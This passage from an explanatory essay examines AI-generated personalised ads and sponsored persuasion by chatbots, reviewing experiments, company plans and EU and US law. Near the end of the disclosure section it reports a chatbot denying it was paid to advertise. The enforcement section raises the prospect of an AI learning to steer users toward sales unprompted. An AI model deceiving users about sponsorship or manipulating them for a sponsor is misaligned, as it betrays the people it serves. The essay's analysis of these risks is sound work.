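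Personality might be a better guide than age or sex. A group at the University of Bristol had ChatGPT rewrite public health ads for people more or less open to new experiences. Participants found the matching versions more persuasive than the mismatched ones, the researchers write in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. The donation experiments suggest another explanation, that a bad match puts people off and a good one does no better than a plain ad.

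Meguellati and colleagues also tested ads matched to personality, showing 400 people one-line phone ads written by the older model GPT-3.5. People high in openness rated the ad written for them 4.14 out of 5, and other people rated it 3.71. An ad written for anxious people did no better with them than with other people. The openness result compares different people's ratings of the same ad, and open-minded people may like new phones more regardless of the ad.

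Jake Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, is more optimistic about tailoring. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) presents the common theme of the research as individual messages beating generic ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting, which fits the experiments above better. But Teeny also points out that demographic facts may be too broad to be useful, which is a fair reply to the sceptics. El Fraihi and colleagues tailored by age or sex, and even Hackenburg's models had only a page or so about each person. A platform with years of someone's clicks might do better, but none of these experiments tested this richest version of Rosenberg's idea.

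### A sponsor's agent in conversation

The evidence for conversation is much stronger. In Hackenburg's experiments, talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

A shopping experiment tests more directly what a sponsor wants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest, and people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

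When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did about equally well.

The researchers also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as people who had not. Advertisers can learn more from this result than from a click, but it isn't a sale, since nobody paid for the book.

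The chatbot could respond to what each reader said they wanted to read, and the experiment did not test whether a stored profile would have helped. A smaller experiment suggests that a profile may not be needed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced a made-up situation that they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about. An AI assistant tended to persuade them more than an expert did, even when it did not tailor its message to them.

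Rosenberg has always worried more about conversation than about images, and the experiments support this. They give less support to his idea of an ad that succeeds because every colour and font suits the viewer.

### What the companies offer

Meta aims to fully automate advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that advertisers would increasingly supply just a business objective and a means of payment. According to 404 Media, he expected the AI system to do the rest, including finding the customers and generating video "personalized in different ways". This is close to Rosenberg's description, in which the sponsor also gives the system an objective.

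Advertisers' visible uses of these tools are more modest, as the Ticketmaster ads showed. Zaino reports that in a 2025 survey by an advertising trade body, more than 40% of American agency and marketing professionals were using generative AI to produce several versions of video ads. Producing versions is now common, but the platform still chooses between them.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *NextAds* that most personalised video systems pick from a small stock of professionally made ads. They propose generating a video for the viewer at the moment of showing it. One AI agent would plan the ad from the user's profile, a second would produce it, and a third would check it for false claims, privacy problems and poor quality. A fourth would revise the next ad based on how long the person watched and whether they bought anything.

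This research design is nearly the same as the system Rosenberg described three years earlier. The third agent would do the checking that people could not keep up with. In early trials, existing models showed promise in personalising ads but had trouble representing the product accurately and producing enough variety.

Cost is one reason companies hold back. In the auction example, a personal picture that brought the same gain as the AI pictures in the Google test would add only 0.71 cents to the value of each showing. A company can spread the cost of one picture over millions of showings, but a picture for a single viewer has to earn back its cost at once. Quartz also says that most real-time personalisation still consists of one-off demonstrations because of the price of computing. In May 2026 Teeny said that feeds shaped entirely around one person had not arrived, and that AI was more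 useful for targeting ads than for personalising them. NPR's late-November summary of Javaid (2026), *Postmortem of AI ads*, also describes "hyper-specific audiences" as a future development.

Competing companies have moved faster to put ads in chatbots. Quartz reported that Google was testing ads in its chatbot's answers while OpenAI was hiring staff for an advertising platform. By March 2026 OpenAI had begun to show ads to ChatGPT users, according to CU Boulder's *Prompt response*. Salvi and his co-authors recall that companies in the industry had previously called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

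OpenAI says its ads will suit the context of a conversation. Pooja Iyer, who teaches advertising at the University of Colorado Boulder, isn't sure what that means. She expects ChatGPT to combine everything it knows about a user, so someone who asks about fitness might get an ad based on a different problem they once mentioned, though OpenAI hasn't announced this. The separate ad blocks OpenAI proposed are also very different from the persuading chatbot in the book experiment, even if the same company could build both.

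Anthropic, by contrast, used its refusal to run ads in its chatbot, Claude, as a selling point. In its Super Bowl commercial, a thin man asks his trainer, who represents a chatbot, how to get stronger, and the trainer tries to sell him shoe inserts. The commercial ends with a message that ads are coming to AI, "But not to Claude." Rosenberg had expected all the major platforms to compete in this kind of advertising. But Anthropic had no advertising business to protect, so its refusal is weak evidence of what Meta or Google will do.

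The race Rosenberg predicted has begun, but so far companies are competing to automate ads and put them in chatbots. They talk about generating a new ad for each viewer, and researchers design such ads.

### The case for relevant ads

Advertisers have a reasonable defence. Iyer argues that someone has to pay for training models and running data centres, and that subscriptions cannot cover the full cost, just as readers' payments alone could not have funded newspapers. She also cites studies in which about three in four consumers prefer ads that fit their interests. Salvi and his co-authors accept that a shopping assistant could help people put vague wishes into words and navigate a huge catalogue.

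Small businesses benefit mainly because AI makes ads cheap to produce. If a computer scientist with no advertising experience can pick AI ads that beat professional ones, so can a shop owner, without knowing anything about the viewer. But the personal WhatsApp videos suit companies that can spread the cost of the avatar over many customers.

People like relevant ads only up to a point. Zaino cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that almost half of customers consider personalised messages irrelevant or intrusive. Iyer gives the example of an anti-abortion group that, in his view, went too far by using phone location data to send ads to women who had visited Planned Parenthood clinics.

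An offer that suits the viewer does not always save the viewer money. Quartz describes a retailer, cited by the consultancy McKinsey, that used AI to target promotions and saw sales rise by up to 2% and margins by up to 3%. In Quartz's reading, the software identified which shoppers would buy only with a discount and which would pay full price.

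## The limits Rosenberg proposed and how they compare with the law

Rosenberg's April 2023 article for VentureBeat sets no specific limit on advertising. He had just signed the "Pause Letter", an open letter about the risks of large-scale generative AI, and he asked only for protections against using such technology in "deceptive, coercive or manipulative ways". His concrete proposals appear in other pieces, mostly about conversation or headsets:

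- 2022: subscriptions instead of advertising in the metaverse. *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that he considered this the only solution to its privacy and ethical problems.
- 28 April 2023: a ban on "closing the loop" around users to persuade them. Rosenberg gave one example in the workshop paper, a bar on tracking people's emotional reactions through voice, face or other bodily signals.
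- July 2023: a ban on AI systems that use real-time human feedback for persuasion, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank.
- 2025: a longer list in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*. Rosenberg repeats the ban on real-time loops and adds that platforms should not keep the location and behaviour data their eyewear collects. He wants limits on emotional data, and notice to users whenever a system monitors their emotions. Virtual spokespersons should look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. Virtual product placements, which are sponsored objects inserted into what a headset wearer sees, should glow or shimmer. No AI character should copy the user's own face, voice, gestures or way of speaking.

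### What these limits would do to an image ad

The ban on real-time loops suits conversational ads much better than image ads. In the earlier example of the hiker and the van ads, the system learns only between viewings. If "real time" means during the interaction, as Rosenberg's examples suggest, the ban doesn't cover these ads. A broader reading that covers any use of people's reactions to improve persuasion would also outlaw A/B testing, and probably the click predictions that the ad auction depends on.

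A lawmaker could choose a rule in between and prohibit a system from using a person's reactions to adjust what it tries on them next. A/B tests would stay legal because they average over thousands of people, but the system could no longer respond to the hiker's click on a practical headline by showing him more headlines like it. Rosenberg has not proposed this rule. It would also prohibit some ordinary targeted advertising, where software uses the viewer's past clicks to choose among existing parts.

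Rosenberg wants to ban AI systems from using people's verbal reactions to target them. A chatbot can't hold a conversation without using what the other person says, so the ban would come close to prohibiting sponsored persuasion in dialogue. In the e-book experiment, it would have ruled out the chatbot instructed to persuade, but probably not the neutral one.

A ban on emotion tracking would do little about image ads, which can rely on browsing and purchase history, as the personalized WhatsApp videos in India did. Advertisers would also lose little from the ban today if, as much of the research suggests, software reads emotions poorly. That is an argument for passing it early, before companies have built businesses on emotion tracking that they would want to protect.

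Limits on storage would have the largest effect if lawmakers extended them to the web, because advertisers need stored clicks and purchases to build profiles, retarget people and learn from one ad to the next. But Rosenberg proposed the limit for eyewear, arguing that a headset needs to know where its wearer is only at the present moment. Personal information also added little to persuasion in Hackenburg's political experiments, so a storage limit might protect privacy more than it reduces persuasion.

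The ban on copying applies directly to pictures. In the April article, Rosenberg cited Stanford research in which people were 20% more likely to vote for a politician whose face included some of their own features. A ban would stop a carmaker from adding the hiker's features to the face of the van's driver. The carmaker could still choose a type of face the hiker tends to trust, because that doesn't require a photograph of him.

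Rosenberg's disclosure rules add less. A car ad in a marked slot already shows who is selling the car, and the driver in the picture doesn't speak. The hiker can't tell that a system made the ad for him or what data it used, and he still couldn't if the sponsor were announced, as Rosenberg proposes.

### Whether people notice a disclosure

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, tested written disclosure in a chatbot. Their software identifies the topic of a user's request, picks a matching product, and builds a profile of the user from the chat history. It then prompts the language model to work the product into its answer. For example, a user who asks for a diet and exercise routine gets a plan that recommends the app MyFitnessPal.

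The experiment had 179 participants, who did not know it was about advertising. Some used a chatbot without ads, some got hidden ads, and 58 got ads with a disclosure. Of those 58, 30 (51.7%) noticed the disclosure, and only two clicked on it. With a group this small, the true rate of noticing could plausibly be from about 39% to 65%.

Some people who did notice reacted strongly. One complained that the chatbot "LIED to me" when it denied being paid to advertise. Many more people asked the chatbot to change its advertising ("Remove the portion about Nike, please") than clicked on the disclosure. Participants viewed products 19.1% more positively when GPT-4o promoted them without disclosure than in any other group. The disclosure may therefore have had some effect even though half the people missed it, but each of these groups had only about thirty members.

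Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many users preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful, although the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks.

This is good evidence against relying on a small written label, but weaker evidence against Rosenberg's proposal, since a listener can't easily overlook a spokesperson who says aloud that a carmaker is paying for the conversation. Tang and his colleagues draw a similar lesson, and want privacy controls inside the chat and rules restricting ads in sensitive areas such as health.

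### Ads matched to the page

A different approach is to match ads to the content of a page rather than to the reader's profile. Everyone who reads an article about mountain walks could see the green van on the forest road, whether or not they have children. AI could still generate the picture, but it would have no stored facts about the reader to use.

The main objection to such limits is financial. In *Target(ed) Advertising*, Bambauer (2025) writes that targeted ads earn apps and platforms more than untargeted ones, and that free services depend on this income. He also thinks targeted ads create serious privacy risks, and that neither scholars nor policymakers have found a rule that addresses both concerns.

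The approach also works less well in a chatbot, where the "page" is whatever the user has just typed. Tang and Shin point out that a request for a quick weeknight dinner suggests a working parent, and that a long chat history can amount to a detailed profile. An ad matched only to the latest question would still be less intrusive than one that draws on months of conversation.

### European law on manipulation and emotion

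The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was still a draft when Rosenberg criticised it in July 2023. He wrote in the CEPA article that it dealt with these issues only "peripherally", for example by limiting real-time biometric sensing, and that it did not mention conversational AI. The criticism was a little unfair, because the European Commission's 2021 draft already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

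The final Act has a stronger rule on manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

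The Act would almost certainly allow the hiker's van ad, because an autumn forest deceives nobody and buying a van he can afford is not significant harm. Its introductory text also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The simulated couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse are much more deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. Older EU consumer law is better suited to that case, because it already bans traders from posing as consumers.

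The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, companies must tell people when they use one. *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026) lists this duty among the rules that began to apply in August. Rosenberg asked for such notice, but also for limits on using emotions to persuade. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so these rules don't cover a chatbot that judges someone's mood from typed words.

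The Act also classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", which carries extra duties. These duties do not yet apply, because a 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

### European law on labels and profiles

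Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, covers labelling. Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that companies must tell people when they are interacting directly with certain AI systems. Generated content must carry a mark that software can read, and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, so it is too early to judge compliance. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

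The mark on the hiker's picture is for software to read, so a viewer may see no label, although some news reports describe this rule as requiring labels on all AI-generated content. The Act requires a visible label if the picture is a deepfake, which it defines as content that resembles existing people, objects or places and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic image of a real van on a road it never drove might qualify, though an invented driver resembles no existing person.

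The final Act therefore addresses about half of Rosenberg's criticism. It covers chatbots and requires that people be told they are talking to a machine. Rosenberg also wanted to forbid chatbots from using people's reactions to persuade them, but the Act mostly forbids harmful results, so a chatbot may use this method as long as it avoids the harms in Article 5. Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre, also considers existing EU rules insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a planned consumer law.

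The EU's Digital Services Act limits how online platforms use profiles to target ads. A platform must label each ad, name the sponsor and whoever paid for it, and give the main criteria for choosing who sees it. It may not use sensitive data, such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions, to profile people for ad targeting. This rules out political affiliation, which is on Rosenberg's list of profile data, but platforms may still use taste, education and buying habits.

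The criteria also explain only why the hiker saw an ad. They don't have to explain why the van was green or the driver was his age, because lawmakers wrote the rule for ads made before the viewer arrived.

Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. But it is difficult to know which users are minors. Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* describes OpenAI's promise that, during its test, it will not show ads to users it predicts are under 18. That promise depends on an age-prediction model that no outside party has audited.

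These rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A private conversation with an AI assistant does not clearly fit that description, so the stricter European rules on profiling cover the image ad better than the dialogue, the form that worries Rosenberg more.

### American law

A New York law covers one part of an ad, the people shown in it. An ad must conspicuously disclose that it contains a "synthetic performer", roughly a digitally created human who is not a recognisable real performer. This duty applies whether or not the ad misleads anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026).

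The generated driver in the van would probably count, but the law is poorly suited to ads generated for each viewer. The text published by the New York State Senate requires disclosure only if whoever makes the ad has "actual knowledge" of the performer, and it may be that nobody at the carmaker has seen the hiker's ad. A carmaker that asked for pictures with drivers could hardly claim it didn't know, but one that left the choice to the platform might try. Loeb & Loeb's *Will there be a New York law requiring disclosure of AI use* (2025) explains that the advertiser is liable, not the platform that distributes the ad. Lawmakers also exempted audio-only ads, which would include a sponsored voice in someone's earbuds.

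According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A thousand unlabelled generated ads would bring $4,996,000 in penalties if each ad counted as a violation, but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counted as one. Hilfer (2026) adds in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* that a presidential executive order has left it unclear whether federal law will override such state laws.

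Federal law has a broader test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that causes consumers substantial injury if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit outweighs it. The agency noted in a post that firms were beginning to use generative AI to influence people's beliefs, emotions and behaviour. As under Article 5, a case depends on proving harm, and one persuasive car ad seldom causes enough harm to meet the test.

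### Free speech

In the United States, several of Rosenberg's limits would face a First Amendment challenge. Governments may restrict truthful advertising only if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing to doctors. Drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches to each doctor, which is close to what Rosenberg wants to prevent.

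The best reply is to regulate data collection rather than the message. Vermont's law singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. A rule against anyone storing a headset wearer's eye movements would apply whatever the purpose, so it would have a better chance in court than a ban on feedback "for persuasive purposes". Courts are also more tolerant of rules that make advertisers state plain facts, such as who is paying. Even ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), which opposes banning targeted advertising, recommends disclosure of paid content.

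The reply is weakest for political messages, which American courts protect most strongly. Rosenberg fears propaganda more than sales pitches, so his bans would be hardest to defend in the cases that worry him most.

### Enforcement

Tech Policy Press' *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster* asks how a regulator could tell an AI's "quirky personality" from steering that the AI learned by trial and error because it produced sales. An AI could learn to steer users this way without anyone instructing it to manipulate them. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls on governments to regulate commercial influence in AI and treats how users can detect such bias as an open problem.

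But a regulator, unlike a user, could demand the instructions a company gives its model and check whether training rewarded sales. If neither settles the matter, the e-book experiment suggests a test. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so any extra preference for them had to come from how the system presented them. An inspector could assign sponsorship at random in a commercial assistant too, and would not need to work out what the AI intended.
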